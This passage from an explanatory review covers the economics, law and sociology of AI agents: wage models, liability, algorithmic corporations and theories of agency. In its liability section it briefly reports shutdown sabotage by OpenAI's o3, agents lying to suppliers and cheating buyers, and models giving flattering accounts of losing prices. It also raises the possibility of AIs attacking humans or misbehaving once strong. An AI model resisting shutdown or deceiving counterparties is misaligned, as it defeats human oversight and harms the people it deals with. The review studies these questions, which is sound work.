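He applies this even to therapy. An AI therapist might lack a human touch, but he argues that enough computing power could make up for it by providing constant availability and perfect information about the patient. That is plausible if patients want to feel better, but the argument fails if a customer specifically wants a human being, because computing power can't supply one.

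*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, describes "nostalgic jobs" that a society reserves for people, such as priest and judge. In their model, wages collapse as the economy approaches full automation, but enough of these jobs can keep wages growing. In Hanson's growth model, people's guaranteed share of output is 25% before intelligent machines arrive. Even if demand for human service preserved only a 5% share, total wages would return to their earlier level once output had grown fivefold, which would take about five years at the growth rate Hanson calculates for this case. Whether human service can sustain wages therefore depends on how much of their growing income people, and perhaps self-directed actors, would spend on it.

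Economists also disagree about whether total wages must fall. Restrepo proves that they can't fall below their level before AI if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If they did, workers could do better by setting up a zone without AI and producing as before. He accepts that the proof fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for other things, such as land. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* uses diminishing returns to argue the opposite. In its standard formula, Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ, Y is output, A is technology, L is labour and K is capital, and the wage is a × Y/L. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, a hundredfold increase in labour cuts the wage by 84% if capital stays the same, and by 37% if capital also grows a hundredfold. If a and b added up to 1, growing both together wouldn't reduce the wage. The formula alone doesn't settle whether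 wages would fall, because better technology could offset the drop.

### Can superintelligence be useless?

In these models, people at least gain cheap products. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* that far more capable agents may bring weaker ones no benefit. In their model, a fixed amount of money circulates among agents, and each agent decides what fractions of its money to spend on its own products and on everyone else's. Each agent cares about its long-run average satisfaction, which depends on how much of its money comes back.

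If there are two agents, A and B, and B spends all its money with A, then A should buy from B only if B's products give A at least twice as much satisfaction per dollar as its own. Suppose A gets 1 unit of satisfaction per dollar from its own products and 1.5 from B's. If A spends everything with B, each holds half the money on average, and A gets 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. If A buys only from itself, it ends up with all the money and gets 1.

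The main theorem concerns two powerful AI agents and two weaker humans. Every buyer gets more satisfaction per dollar from either AI agent than from either human, so the AI agents never buy from the humans. Money the humans spend on AI products never returns to them, so in equilibrium they stop buying those products, and each group trades only within itself.

This assumes that satisfaction per dollar never changes, which means prices can't adjust. In the earlier example, the person would have to keep asking $2 for a design while copies sold them for 2 cents. Nobody would buy from her, and she would soon have no money to spend on reports. If she lowered her price to 2 cents, her designs would be as good a deal as a copy's, and trade could resume. The model also assumes that everything an agent sells is equally good value to a given buyer, which rules out comparative advantage. Cai and colleagues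 leave different types of products to future work.

Something like their result could still happen if prices can't fall far enough. If a copy's design costs 2 cents, and finding the person and checking her design costs 3 cents, a buyer wouldn't want hers even for free. A legal minimum wage could have the same effect. People would then trade with one another much as before and be no worse off, as long as the machines didn't take the land and energy people needed.

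### One copy, three sets of rules

All these models treat a copy as an extra worker or an extra machine. In *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, Gurney and Morstatter (2026) argue that modelers don't have to do this. Ordinary economic institutions assume that the same person has the skill, does the work, bears responsibility for it and receives the pay. With software, a designer can assign each of these roles to a different party. They therefore want researchers to search for untried institutions instead of fitting agents into markets and firms designed for people.

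A simulation demonstrates the idea. Sixteen providers plan routes for eight customers, who post 64 prepaid tasks, and only four tasks can run at a time. The simulation makes one exact copy of each provider's planning software, then applies three sets of rules to the same copies.

| The copy counts as | Economic participants | Who owns the copied skill | Who must do the task | Who gets paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
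| A new supplier | 40 | The copy | The copy | The copy |
| A licence | 24, plus 64 temporary executors without accounts | The original provider | A temporary executor | The original provider |
| A successor | 40 | The successor | The original and its successor jointly | Whichever of them does the task |

The routes, results and completion times were identical under all three sets of rules. Only the number of participants and their rights and duties changed. The income from a copy's work looks like a worker's earnings under the first set and like a return on the original provider's property under the second. Labour's share of income could therefore change with the rules, even if the same software did the same work.

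Gurney and Morstatter say that the simulation shows nothing about efficiency, incentives, equilibrium or realism. Every task succeeded, so the shared duty to finish a task never mattered. A successor inherits its original's commitments but not its money, which could encourage providers to split to escape debts. The simulation couldn't test this either, because every provider started with an empty account.

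They found no complete human equivalent of the successor rules, although parts of the rules resemble what happens when a company splits. They also acknowledge that a wider search might keep leading back to familiar institutions. That would suggest they overestimate how much human limits explain markets and firms.

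## Who owns, owes and pays when the actor is a machine?

In Gurney and Morstatter's simulation, a provider could own a skill or owe a task because the program enforced the rules. Outside a simulation, enforcing ownership and obligations takes courts, police and public registers. Hadfield and Koh point out that even a simple voluntary trade depends on property and contract law, and that people designed these institutions for humans to use.

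| | What it does for exchange | Human trait it relies on | What is missing for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Gives a buyer a lasting claim that others must respect | An owner who can go to court | The legal capacity to own; a delegate's purchases belong to its principal |
| Contract | Lets people trade promises | The person who promised is still there when the promise falls due | Continuity; the agent may have a new model by then, or no longer exist |
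| Identity | Lets traders check a partner's past and find her again | One lasting body per person | A body; one task may involve dozens of short-lived copies |
| Sanctions | Make cheating unprofitable | People mind losing money, freedom or reputation | Anything of their own to lose |

Legal identity is an old invention. Hadfield and Koh note that the Chinese state of Qin imposed surnames in the 4th century BCE so that it could tax and conscript people. In ancient Athens, a man had to register as a citizen before he could own land or use the courts. Companies still have to register before they can sue.

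Ownership depends on an enforcer with both the power and the will to take the owner's side. A program with the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend the money without anyone's permission. This gives it control of the money but not ownership, because it can't sue if a thief copies the key and empties the wallet. A state may lack the power to protect a machine's savings if the assets are out of its reach, or the will if voters see no reason to protect them. Kulveit's complaint about models that assume secure property therefore applies especially to self-directed actors, whose wealth might depend on a government of humans continuing to respect it.

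### Making a person answer for the agent

The simplest design requires every agent to act for a registered person or company and makes that person or company liable for whatever the agent does. This suits delegates, since the principal chose to use the agent and benefits from it.

Hadfield and Koh object that courts rarely make people pay for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent. Even when a manufacturer is liable without being at fault, the law makes exceptions for some unforeseeable events. A principal is normally liable only for acts within the authority she gave, or seemed to give. Someone who tells an AI agent to make $1 million has given it very wide authority, and may have no reliable way to narrow it.

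A principal who can't foresee a particular accident can still decide whether to run the agent at all. Suppose it earns her $500 a month and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each month of causing $600,000 of damage. The expected damage is $600 a month, so she would switch the agent off if she had to pay for all of it. But if she has only $50,000, her expected loss is at most $50 a month, and she'll keep it running. Strict liability therefore works much better when insurance is compulsory, as it already is for cars in many countries.

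In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) raise a different problem, finding the principal. In their example, a woman lets an AI assistant speed up her home internet. It starts 17 copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because one of these AIs connected her to a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

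They also think human liability is insufficient even when investigators find the right human. When a Walmart employee attacks a customer, courts can punish the employee as well as the company, because the employee knew what he was planning and could have chosen not to do it. An agent may similarly be the only party able to prevent a harm.

### Companies with nobody in them

An agent might be able to get legal personhood without any new law. *Algorithmic Entities*, by LoPucki, describes the legal scholar Shawn Bayern's 2014 argument that anyone can confer it by putting an algorithm in control of a limited liability company. The founder sets up the company, adopts an operating agreement that binds it to follow the algorithm's decisions, and resigns as its only member. The company can still own property and sign contracts.

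The trick may not last long, because many American states dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days. Two companies might avoid this by becoming each other's only member, but a court could refuse to accept the arrangement.

LoPucki objects that such companies would mostly be useful to criminals, and he wants to ban them. He also worries that they would register wherever the rules are weakest. Arbel and colleagues reply that large countries can make registration a condition of access to their markets and computing power. That would help with agents that need American customers or data centres, but less with those that need neither.

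### Why punishment can miss

A fine deters cheating if the expected loss is greater than the gain. If an agent gains g by cheating, faces a fine F with probability p, and has assets A, the condition is p × min(F, A) > g, because the agent can't pay more than it has. Suppose a fraud brings in $10,000 and carries a 50% chance of a $30,000 fine. An agent that can pay the full fine expects to lose $15,000, so it refrains, but one that has moved all but $4,000 out of reach expects to lose only $2,000, so it goes ahead.

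Deleting the agent may not help either. If 100 copies share a goal and a court deletes one, the other 99 keep pursuing it, and the owner can replace the deleted copy within minutes.

Arbel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a story about identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin does wrong, the authorities punish Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, this doesn't deter Betty. If the twins care only that one of them succeeds, no matter which, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her own money before a court can take it. The authorities should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second. Copies of a model should likewise be treated as one agent if they share goals and as separate agents if they don't.

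There is a little evidence on whether AI models care about their copies. In 2025 the research group Palisade found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that no other copy existed. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models care about their copies, though the models may just have been reacting to a more alarming prompt.

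Arbel and colleagues also assume that agents respond to penalties. Zhou and Ackerman give some reason to doubt this, because they found that models don't work harder for outcomes they rank highly. But Arbel and colleagues need only the weaker assumption that an agent trying to finish a task will avoid losing the money and computing power the task requires. The agents in Andon Labs' vending-machine tests went to some lengths to protect their bank balances, including lying to suppliers.

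### One key, one agent

In principle, Arbel and colleagues count a group of processes as one agent if together they pursue a coherent set of goals. But nobody can reliably read a model's goals from its parameters, and the processes may come from several companies and last only seconds. Arbel and colleagues therefore propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which would give the agents a reason to sort themselves into groups with coherent goals.

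An A-corp is a corporation that people own and AI agents run. The owner's name goes on a public register, and a managing agent receives a secret digital key. That agent can give other agents limited permissions, such as spending up to $100 or viewing network settings without changing them. Anything an agent does with a valid permission counts as the A-corp's act, and the A-corp pays for any harm from its assets. A court therefore doesn't have to decide whether the agent that signed a contract is the same one that broke it.

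This makes the manager careful about sharing control. Suppose it wants to book its user a flight to Istanbul, and another copy of the same model has instructions to book one to Copenhagen. If the manager gives the copy full access, the copy may spend the budget on the wrong ticket, and the manager would have no legal remedy. It might instead let the copy research taxis to the airport, and give it more access once it proves reliable. Agents that share goals should end up sharing control, and A-corps that misjudge this will waste their money and close.

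Competition of this kind favours companies whose agents work well together, not necessarily ones that obey the law. A company whose agents cooperated in fraud would also survive if it was rarely caught. The process could also take years, and some of the harm from the failures would fall on strangers.

A company may also have too little money to compensate its victims. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners usually lose no more than they put in, so an owner could pay herself the profits every evening and leave almost nothing for victims. They answer that courts can already make owners pay personally when a company has too little capital or serves as cover for fraud, and that registration costs would discourage agents from setting up thousands of companies. Customers can refuse to deal with an A-corp that has no money, but a pedestrian hit by its vehicle has no such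 choice. Partly for this reason, Arbel and colleagues want registration to become compulsory. The pedestrian would then know whom to sue, but she would still need the company to have capital or insurance.

### Rights as a reason to cooperate

Agents in an A-corp don't own it. If a manager's aims differ from the owner's, the owner can withdraw the assets and shut the company down. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Salib and Goldstein propose giving some AI systems their own rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. They argue that this would make humans safer, whether or not AI systems matter morally. If people can switch off or retrain a capable AI at will, it may have little to lose by attacking them first. These rights would let it trade with people, which would give both sides a reason to avoid conflict.

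Suppose an AI could gain 10 a year by trading, or 50 once by seizing resources, after which nobody would deal with it. If it values next year at 90% of this year, trading is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, so it trades. But if it also sees a 20% chance each year that a new government will cancel its rights, trading is worth only 10/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or about 36, and seizing the resources looks better. The proposal therefore depends on whether people can make a promise that binds their successors.

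Trade also makes the AI richer, and so perhaps better able to win a later conflict. Arbel and colleagues discuss the same worry about A-corps, which might behave well until they are strong enough to misbehave. They reply that other A-corps would have a stake in defending the legal order, and that wealth in registered companies is visible and open to seizure, but this visibility helps only while the state still has the power to seize the wealth.

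### Taking personhood apart

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) treat personhood as a bundle of duties and rights, and think it is a mistake to ask whether an AI is a person. In their view, a society can divide up the bundle as it finds useful, much as someone may have the right to use land but not to sell it. An agent could, for example, be liable to penalties without having a vote.

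Leibo and colleagues' main precedent is the ship. When a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the victims, without anyone having to believe that the ship is conscious. They suggest that if a self-directed actor outlives its owner and then causes harm, a court could similarly seize its funds or "arrest" its software. Their other precedent is the Whanganui River, which New Zealand's Parliament made a legal person in 2017 in recognition of its place as an ancestor of the local Māori people. This precedent mainly concerns duties owed to a legal person.

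An AI agent is harder to seize than a ship, because a ship is a large object that eventually enters a port, while an agent can leave copies in ten countries. The agent's money is probably easier to seize than its software. Legislators can also separate the rights and duties of legal personhood only so far, because some depend on others. A duty to pay damages is useless if the agent can't own anything, and ownership is of little use to an agent that can't go to court.

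An abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) objects more generally that legal status matters less than enforcement. For two thousand years, non-human legal persons such as Roman associations, Hindu idols, Islamic endowments and rivers have acted through human officeholders, whom courts can find, question, prosecute and replace. An ownerless agent has no human officeholder, and making it a legal person wouldn't supply one. A-corps only partly meet this objection, because they have human owners but software managers.

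### Do agents with perfect records need money?

Suppose a baker wants fish, a fisher wants firewood and a woodcutter wants bread. No two of them can barter. With one coin, the baker buys fish, the fisher buys firewood and the woodcutter buys bread, and the coin returns to the baker.

A public record would work as well as the coin, which was only evidence that its holder had given something to somebody. When the fisher gives the baker a fish, the record shows the fisher at +1 and the baker at −1. The woodcutter then supplies the fisher, the baker supplies the woodcutter, and everyone is back at zero. People keep contributing because their neighbours stop serving anyone who falls too far below zero.

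In 1998 the economist Narayana Kocherlakota proved that any allocation people can achieve with money, they can also achieve with a complete shared record of past exchanges. The reverse isn't always true, because having no money doesn't show whether someone spent too much or lost everything in a fire. A complete record does show this, so people can use it to help the unlucky in ways that money alone doesn't allow.

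Agents can store every transaction they make, but under Kocherlakota's result those records can replace money only if traders share and trust them, and if entries stay attached to whoever earned them. Otherwise, an agent with a balance of −50 could come back under a new name at zero. Cash works between strangers because the seller doesn't need to know who the buyer is, so agents with weak identities may need money more than villagers do. If a register solved the identity problem, agents could manage without coins, but a ledger of balances in a common unit is very close to a bank account. A full record would also show every seller what a customer had paid elsewhere, which the customer's agent might prefer to hide.

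Hadfield and Koh point out that colleagues in a firm keep up informal deals partly because they can compensate one another later, but an agent trained only to maximise the number of customers it serves has no use for compensation. Its designers may need to give it some form of money or credit before it can make such deals.

### Reputation that an agent can erase

Records also discourage cheating. Suppose a trader meets a new partner every period and can earn 10 honestly or 15 by cheating. If partners can't see her past, she earns more by cheating each time, and eventually nobody trusts strangers. If they can see it and avoid cheats, she earns 15 once and then nothing, while staying honest is worth 100 at a discount factor of 0.9. Michihiro Kandori showed in 1992 how records can sustain cooperation even between people who never meet twice.

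A cheat can undo this by taking a new name, if the new name restores a clean record. The cheat then gains 5 now and pays for the name next period, so honesty is better only if the name costs more than 5/0.9, or about 5.6. A registration fee could therefore deter cheating even if nobody collected a fine, but it would also burden honest newcomers.

Agents may be able to erase bad entries from their records without changing their names. An agent that does so looks just like an honest one with a shorter history. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2025 model by Harry Pei in which traders can manipulate their records. In the model, cooperation always breaks down if the traders live a long time, but it can sometimes survive if their lives are of medium length. This is surprising, because a long future usually makes people more careful about their reputation. It is also a problem for software agents, which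 can run indefinitely.

Permanent records have drawbacks too. Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that broke a contract by accident should stay on a blacklist forever. They add that buyers may mostly choose the few agents with long, favourable histories, and that erasing some records could prevent this. An update can also change an agent's behaviour, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Flash in the mock shop, so an old record may not predict how the agent acts now.

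### A separate economy for agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose giving agents their own markets, which they call sandbox economies. They classify these by whether someone designed them or they emerged on their own, and by how easily events inside them affect the outside economy. They expect a large, unplanned agent economy to form with few barriers around it, so that a shock like the Flash Crash could spread to the rest of the economy.

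A separate currency for agents would be one barrier. Suppose two people's agents want the same holiday flat. One gives way, receives agent currency from the other, and spends it later on something its user cares about more. Regulators would control the exchange of agent currency for ordinary money. If they let people convert only 1% of it a day, a panic among agents couldn't pull out most of the money in an afternoon.

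Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a completely sealed economy would be useless, since users want real goods such as flats. They also note that no single actor controls how open the economy is. Anyone who connects it to the outside benefits, while everyone shares the extra risk. If the official limits were tight, people would probably also trade agent currency privately. A separate currency doesn't make agents equal, and Tomašev and colleagues worry that very fast negotiation would multiply the advantage of people with better agents.

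### The law in late 2026

Existing contract law mostly attributes a machine's actions to a person. Since 2000, American federal law has accepted contracts that software forms, provided that the software's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges asked what the programmer had known. That test works for programs with fixed rules, but an AI agent's developer may not know what it will trade. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice on refunds and rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The appeals court in Amazon's case against Perplexity likewise treated the user as the one who visits the shop.

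Payment rules often assume that the payer is human. EU law generally requires a payer to confirm an online payment with two of three things: something she knows, something she has, or something she is, such as a fingerprint. An agent can hold a password but has no fingerprint. American rules protect bank customers against transfers that another person makes without authority, and define a person as a human being or an organisation, so it isn't obvious how they apply when a customer's own agent buys the wrong thing.

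Company law allows agents a slightly larger role. Delaware requires directors to be human, but Wyoming and Tennessee recognise companies that members govern through software. Arbel and colleagues note that the US Treasury now exempts American companies from reporting who owns them, which weakens the disclosure that A-corps would need. The EU has moved towards stricter liability for makers. Its revised rules treat software as a product and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026.

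Argentina has gone furthest towards creating a special type of company for AI agents, though only in a bill, which President Javier Milei's government sent to Congress on 29 May 2026. The bill would create "automated companies" that need no employees. Milei promoted them as non-human corporations, but they would need a human administrator to oversee them, according to CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans*. Sources disagree about who would pay. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, reports that the bill requires a human promoter with unlimited liability. Pessarini, in *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"*, describes limited liability, with owners personally liable if the harm was intentional. Intent would be hard to prove when an algorithm made the decision.

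The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that legal personhood would give AI a master key to the economic and political system. Arbel and colleagues reply in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that agents will enter that system anyway, and that registered companies would at least make them visible. But they criticise the bill for requiring little more than the word "Automatizada" in the company's name. The bill makes the company liable for harm its agents cause, but includes no digital keys or register that would let a victim find out which company's agents were involved. Pessarini reports that the academic proposal behind the bill also included insurance, a human committee with joint liability and an off switch, none of which the bill specifies. The bill was still in committee in late September.

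## Which sociological theories already allow for non-human actors?

Whether a program takes part in social life depends on which sociological theory is used, because each theory already includes an idea of who can take part. Some of the founders of sociology had only people in mind. Later theorists, often without thinking about software, allowed for anything that holds resources, sends messages or changes what others do.

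### Behaviour that means something to somebody

Weber's *Definition of Sociology* counts behaviour as action only if the actor attaches a meaning to it, and as social action if that meaning also takes account of what others do. In Weber's example, a collision between two cyclists is just an event, but their attempts to avoid each other are social action.

Weber thought that we can make sense of a machine only through the purposes people have in making and using it. This works for a trading program with fixed rules. If the program sells whenever a share falls by 2%, a sociologist can ask the programmer why she chose that rule, and her answer explains the sale.

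Weber's idea of social action works less well for programs that find their own rules. In *Machine learning and social action in markets*, Borch and Min (2023) drew on 213 interviews, 94 of them with people at firms that use machine learning, and concluded that the idea doesn't fit such systems. The developer can say that she wants a profit, but she wants one from every trade the program makes, so this doesn't explain why the program bought one share and not another. Borch's 2026 book *Trading Beyond Understanding* describes systems that are opaque even to their designers.

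Weber's text leaves a little more room for non-human actors. He admitted that the line between meaningful action and mere reaction is not sharp, and that much habitual behaviour falls near it. He also accepted that things without meaning, such as fatigue and mortality, affect what people do. A follower of Weber could treat machine-made trades the same way, as conditions that human traders respond to. But if machines mostly trade with one another, this approach leaves most of the market unexplained.

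Language models make the question harder because they give reasons for what they do. Some of the Gemini sellers in Lee's pricing experiment wrote flattering explanations of prices that were losing them money. Weber knew that people's stated motives can hide their real ones, even from themselves, and wanted sociologists to check every interpretation against what happened. Researchers can check an agent's notes in the same way, without first deciding whether the agent fits his definition. If the notes predict its behaviour well, they are useful evidence, even though they don't show that anything has meaning for the agent.

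His work on how calculation and bureaucracy come to govern people's lives doesn't require machines to be actors. In *Field Theory*, Nelson (2026) applies it to software that tracks warehouse workers and drivers.

### Obligation and trust

Durkheim (1902), in *Division of Labor, Book 1*, distinguishes two ways a society holds together. In mechanical solidarity, people live in much the same way and share strong beliefs, and a crime offends them all. In organic solidarity, people specialise, and they share fewer beliefs but need one another more, as a baker needs a miller. As organic solidarity grows, laws that punish offences against common beliefs become less important than laws that make someone put things right, for example by compensating the other party for a broken contract.

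Copies of one model are more alike than the members of any human society, but mechanical solidarity also requires members to feel bound by their shared beliefs, and nobody can show that software feels anything. Compensation doesn't require feeling, since an agent can pay damages without guilt.

Mutual dependence only partly carries over to AI agents. A workshop that loses its only welder is in trouble, but one that loses an agent can start another copy within minutes. The workshop depends on the company that supplies the model and hardly at all on the particular agent. Specialisation among agents may therefore make firms dependent on their suppliers without making the agents dependent on one another.

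Mark Granovetter's 1985 theory relies less on shared morality. He argued that economic life is embedded in personal relations, and that people mostly trust people they have dealt with before or people an acquaintance can vouch for. Information from past dealings is detailed and easy to get, and a partner who wants more business has a reason to behave well. Over time, the relationship itself also creates expectations. Granovetter added that trusted people have the best opportunities to cheat, which is why embezzlers are often trusted employees.

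Agents can do much of this without being human. They can store a supplier's track record and value repeat business if their principals will still be trading next year. It is less clear whether they develop the expectations that keep people honest when cheating would be profitable. The GPT-5.1 sellers that knew more than their buyers kept cheating even in repeated rounds.

Granovetter's theory also requires partners who persist from one deal to the next. If a firm starts a new copy of an agent for every negotiation, the agents have no shared history. The firms still do, but that history helps only if someone gives the agents the records.

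### When does a group count as an actor?

In *The Asymmetric Society* (1982), James Coleman described companies, unions and governments as a second kind of person, made up of positions. A bank keeps its debts and contracts even after every employee has left. In his later theory, an actor needs only to control some resources and have an interest in some resources. It trades resources that matter less to it for ones that matter more.

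Coleman also proposed a way to calculate power. Let cᵢⱼ be the share of resource j that actor i controls, and xⱼᵢ the share of i's interest that lies in j. An actor's power is the total value of what it controls, rᵢ = Σⱼ cᵢⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is the value of resource j. That value is the sum of all actors' interests in the resource, weighted by their power, vⱼ = Σᵢ xⱼᵢrᵢ.

Suppose a shop controls its goods and a customer controls her spending. She puts 80% of her interest in the shop's goods and 20% in keeping her money for other uses. The shop has many customers, so it puts 10% of its interest in her spending. If their power adds up to 1 and hers is r, then r = 0.2r + 0.1(1 − r), which gives her about 11% of the power. Now suppose she gets an agent that easily finds similar goods elsewhere, so her interest in this shop's goods falls to 20% and her interest in keeping her money rises to 80%. Then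 r = 0.8r + 0.1(1 − r), and her share rises to 33%.

The agent changes the balance of power, but it isn't an actor in Coleman's equations because it has no interests of its own. A self-directed actor would be included on the same terms as a company. Coleman's main worry was that people increasingly deal with organisations that have far more resources and information than they do. Agents won't remove that imbalance if companies can afford better ones.

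Coleman's definition gives little help in deciding when many parts make up one actor. Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) addresses this by requiring a group to form beliefs and goals and act on them fairly consistently, which is harder than it sounds. Suppose three purchasing agents vote on whether to order from a new supplier, and all agree that they should order only if the supplier is reliable and the price is fair.

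| | Is the supplier reliable? | Is the price fair? | Should we order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each condition, but a majority also rejects the order. The group can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the conditions, but it will then place an order that two of its three members oppose. List and Pettit conclude that a group's view can differ from what most of its members think, which is a reason to treat the group as an agent in its own right. The argument does not require human voters. Copies of one model with the same information would probably all vote the same way, but copies that had read different documents could reach the same contradiction.

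A market fails this test because it has no beliefs to keep consistent. Some companies may also fail it at times. According to ScienceNordic, managers of trading firms struggle to keep track of their traders' algorithms, which can trade against each other. In 2012 the American firm Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes after its system unexpectedly activated some old algorithms. The firm was hardly acting on consistent beliefs during that time, but it still bore the loss.

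### Actors made partly of equipment

Bruno Latour, the best-known proponent of actor-network theory, defined an actor as anything that makes a difference to what happens. In one of his examples, a hotel manager is tired of asking guests to return their keys, so he attaches a heavy weight to each one. Guests who ignored his requests now hand in their keys because the weight is a nuisance to carry, so the weight is an actor in Latour's sense.

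Michel Callon applied this idea to markets in 1998. He argued that people aren't naturally the calculating actors of economics textbooks, but can become more like them with the right equipment. One of his examples, from fieldwork by Marie-France Garcia, is a strawberry auction that opened in the Sologne region of France in the early 1980s. Growers had previously sold to dealers they knew. At the auction, growers and buyers sat apart while an electronic board displayed each batch and its price. The equipment made it much easier for the same people to compare batches and prices the way economists assume people do.

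By this reasoning, the actor in an agent market is a model together with its prompt, its list of sellers and the rules for presenting offers to it. Several experiments support this. Some models shopped much worse when given a longer list of search results, and Bichler and colleagues lowered prices by changing how they connected the models to the market.

One drawback of Latour's definition is that a till receipt can be as much an actor as a shopping agent. In *Artificial Intelligence and Social Action*, Schrape (2025) also thinks that people and technology share agency, but he distinguishes five levels of it.

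An economic theory can be part of the equipment too. In the 1970s, options traders in Chicago began to use the Black-Scholes formula, and prices moved closer to the ones it predicted. Callon calls this kind of effect performativity. Borch and Min think sociologists need to reconsider the idea because of self-learning programs. Their view makes sense, since such a program may follow patterns that no economist has written down as a theory.

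### How trading algorithms respond to one another

Karin Knorr Cetina and Urs Bruegger studied currency traders in banks around 2000. The traders spoke of the market on their screens almost as a living thing. It held their attention and drew them back because it kept changing and they never fully knew it. Knorr Cetina argues that people can form social bonds with objects of this kind. Alex Preda found that people who traded alone talked aloud to the unseen others in the market, calling them "guys" and "dudes". These bonds still require at least one human participant.

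In *How Algorithms Interact*, MacKenzie (2019) follows a suggestion by Knorr Cetina and studies markets in which neither the buyer nor the seller is a person. He takes the term "interaction order" from Erving Goffman, who used it for patterns of behaviour among people in each other's presence, such as queuing and saving face. MacKenzie applies it to the effects that trading algorithms have on one another. His evidence comes from 185 interviews, mostly in Chicago and New York, with people who design, use or regulate these algorithms or run the exchanges.

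The algorithms interact mainly through the exchange's order book, the list of all current bids and offers. They read it and respond by adding, changing or cancelling orders. At any given price, most exchanges fill the earliest order first. Firms therefore pay to keep their computers close to the exchange's, since an order too far back in the queue may never lead to a trade. Some American share exchanges offer special types of order that help certain algorithms reach the front, and critics object to these as they would to queue-jumping.

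Algorithms also deceive one another. An algorithm might predict the price by adding up the offers to sell, counting those at the best price in full, those one step away at half and those two steps away at a quarter. A trader could add 500 shares to this total by placing a fake offer of 2,000 shares two steps away. A fake offer of 500 shares at the best price would have the same effect, but somebody might accept it before she cancelled it.

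Spoofing is placing orders one intends to cancel. One of MacKenzie's interviewees grew suspicious of some orders at the best price that kept getting larger, because each increase sent them to the back of the queue, where they were less likely to be filled. That makes little sense for a trader who wants to trade. Other deception is legal, such as splitting an investor's large order into small pieces so that nobody notices it.

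Events outside the market affect how the algorithms behave. After the first American criminal prosecution for spoofing began in October 2014, one trader's algorithms detected far less spoofing within three weeks. In currency markets, big banks persuaded many trading venues to give the banks' algorithms up to a second to reject a trade. Faster firms could no longer profit from the banks' outdated prices, so they changed their strategies.

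MacKenzie relied mostly on what people told him about their trading programs, many of which were simple and interacted only through orders. He also notes that people, not the programs, get angry about queue-jumping and face prosecution for spoofing. Even so, his work shows that sociologists can study strategy and deception among machines without deciding whether the machines have intentions.

The Conversation's *Financial trading bots have fascinating similarities to people* compares the algorithms in the Flash Crash to people who lose their autonomy in a crowd. The comparison doesn't fit very well if, as Kirilenko and colleagues concluded, high-frequency traders behaved much as usual that day.

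### Communication without a mind

Niklas Luhmann argued that society consists of communications, and that people are part of its environment. Communication requires somebody to select information and convey it, and somebody else to understand that they have done so. In the economy, the basic communication is a payment, which lets the recipient make further payments whether it came from an agent or a person.

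Luhmann still assumed that minds in the environment did the understanding. Elena Esposito argues that an algorithm can be a partner in communication without being intelligent. She prefers the term "artificial communication", which Solaroli and Garzonio (2026) list among the key concepts in their article on the sociology of generative AI. In web search, for example, people link to pages for their own reasons, a search engine uses those links to rank the pages, and the user gets an answer that nobody had planned.

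This description fits language models well because they learn from what people have written. It may not fit agents that learned mostly from other agents, since their output would draw less and less on human choices.

### Two objections to calling AI an actor

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, think it makes no sense to ask how much agency a model has, because agency is something people attribute to one another in particular situations. They draw on an account in which agency has two dimensions, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility means being able to control one's behaviour, shape it for a purpose and anticipate others' reactions. Accountability means that others can judge one's behaviour, and that one has rights and duties. They examined six well-known definitions of AI agents from the 1990s. All six included control and purpose, but only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi,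 included any part of accountability.

They add that companies have an incentive to present AI systems as agents, because they can then shift blame onto the systems. Air Canada tried something like this with its chatbot.

This objection would no longer apply to an AI program if courts and customers began to hold it answerable for what it did. The program would then be an agent in the sense that Timaite and Castelle accept.

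In *Is Language Social Action?*, Castelle (2026) also criticises sociologists. Agents in their older computer simulations could cooperate, trade or move to another neighbourhood, but he has found no simulation in which they spoke. A language model only picks the next word or part of a word from a list of about 100,000, but it can use those words to promise, flatter or threaten. MacKenzie's order book cannot record promises, flattery or threats, so his approach would need to change for agents that bargain.

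Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi make a different objection in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), which builds on *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025). They consider it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They compare AI instead to markets and bureaucracies, which reduce a complicated world to simple summaries so that many people can coordinate. Every summary leaves something out, and some people benefit from the omissions.

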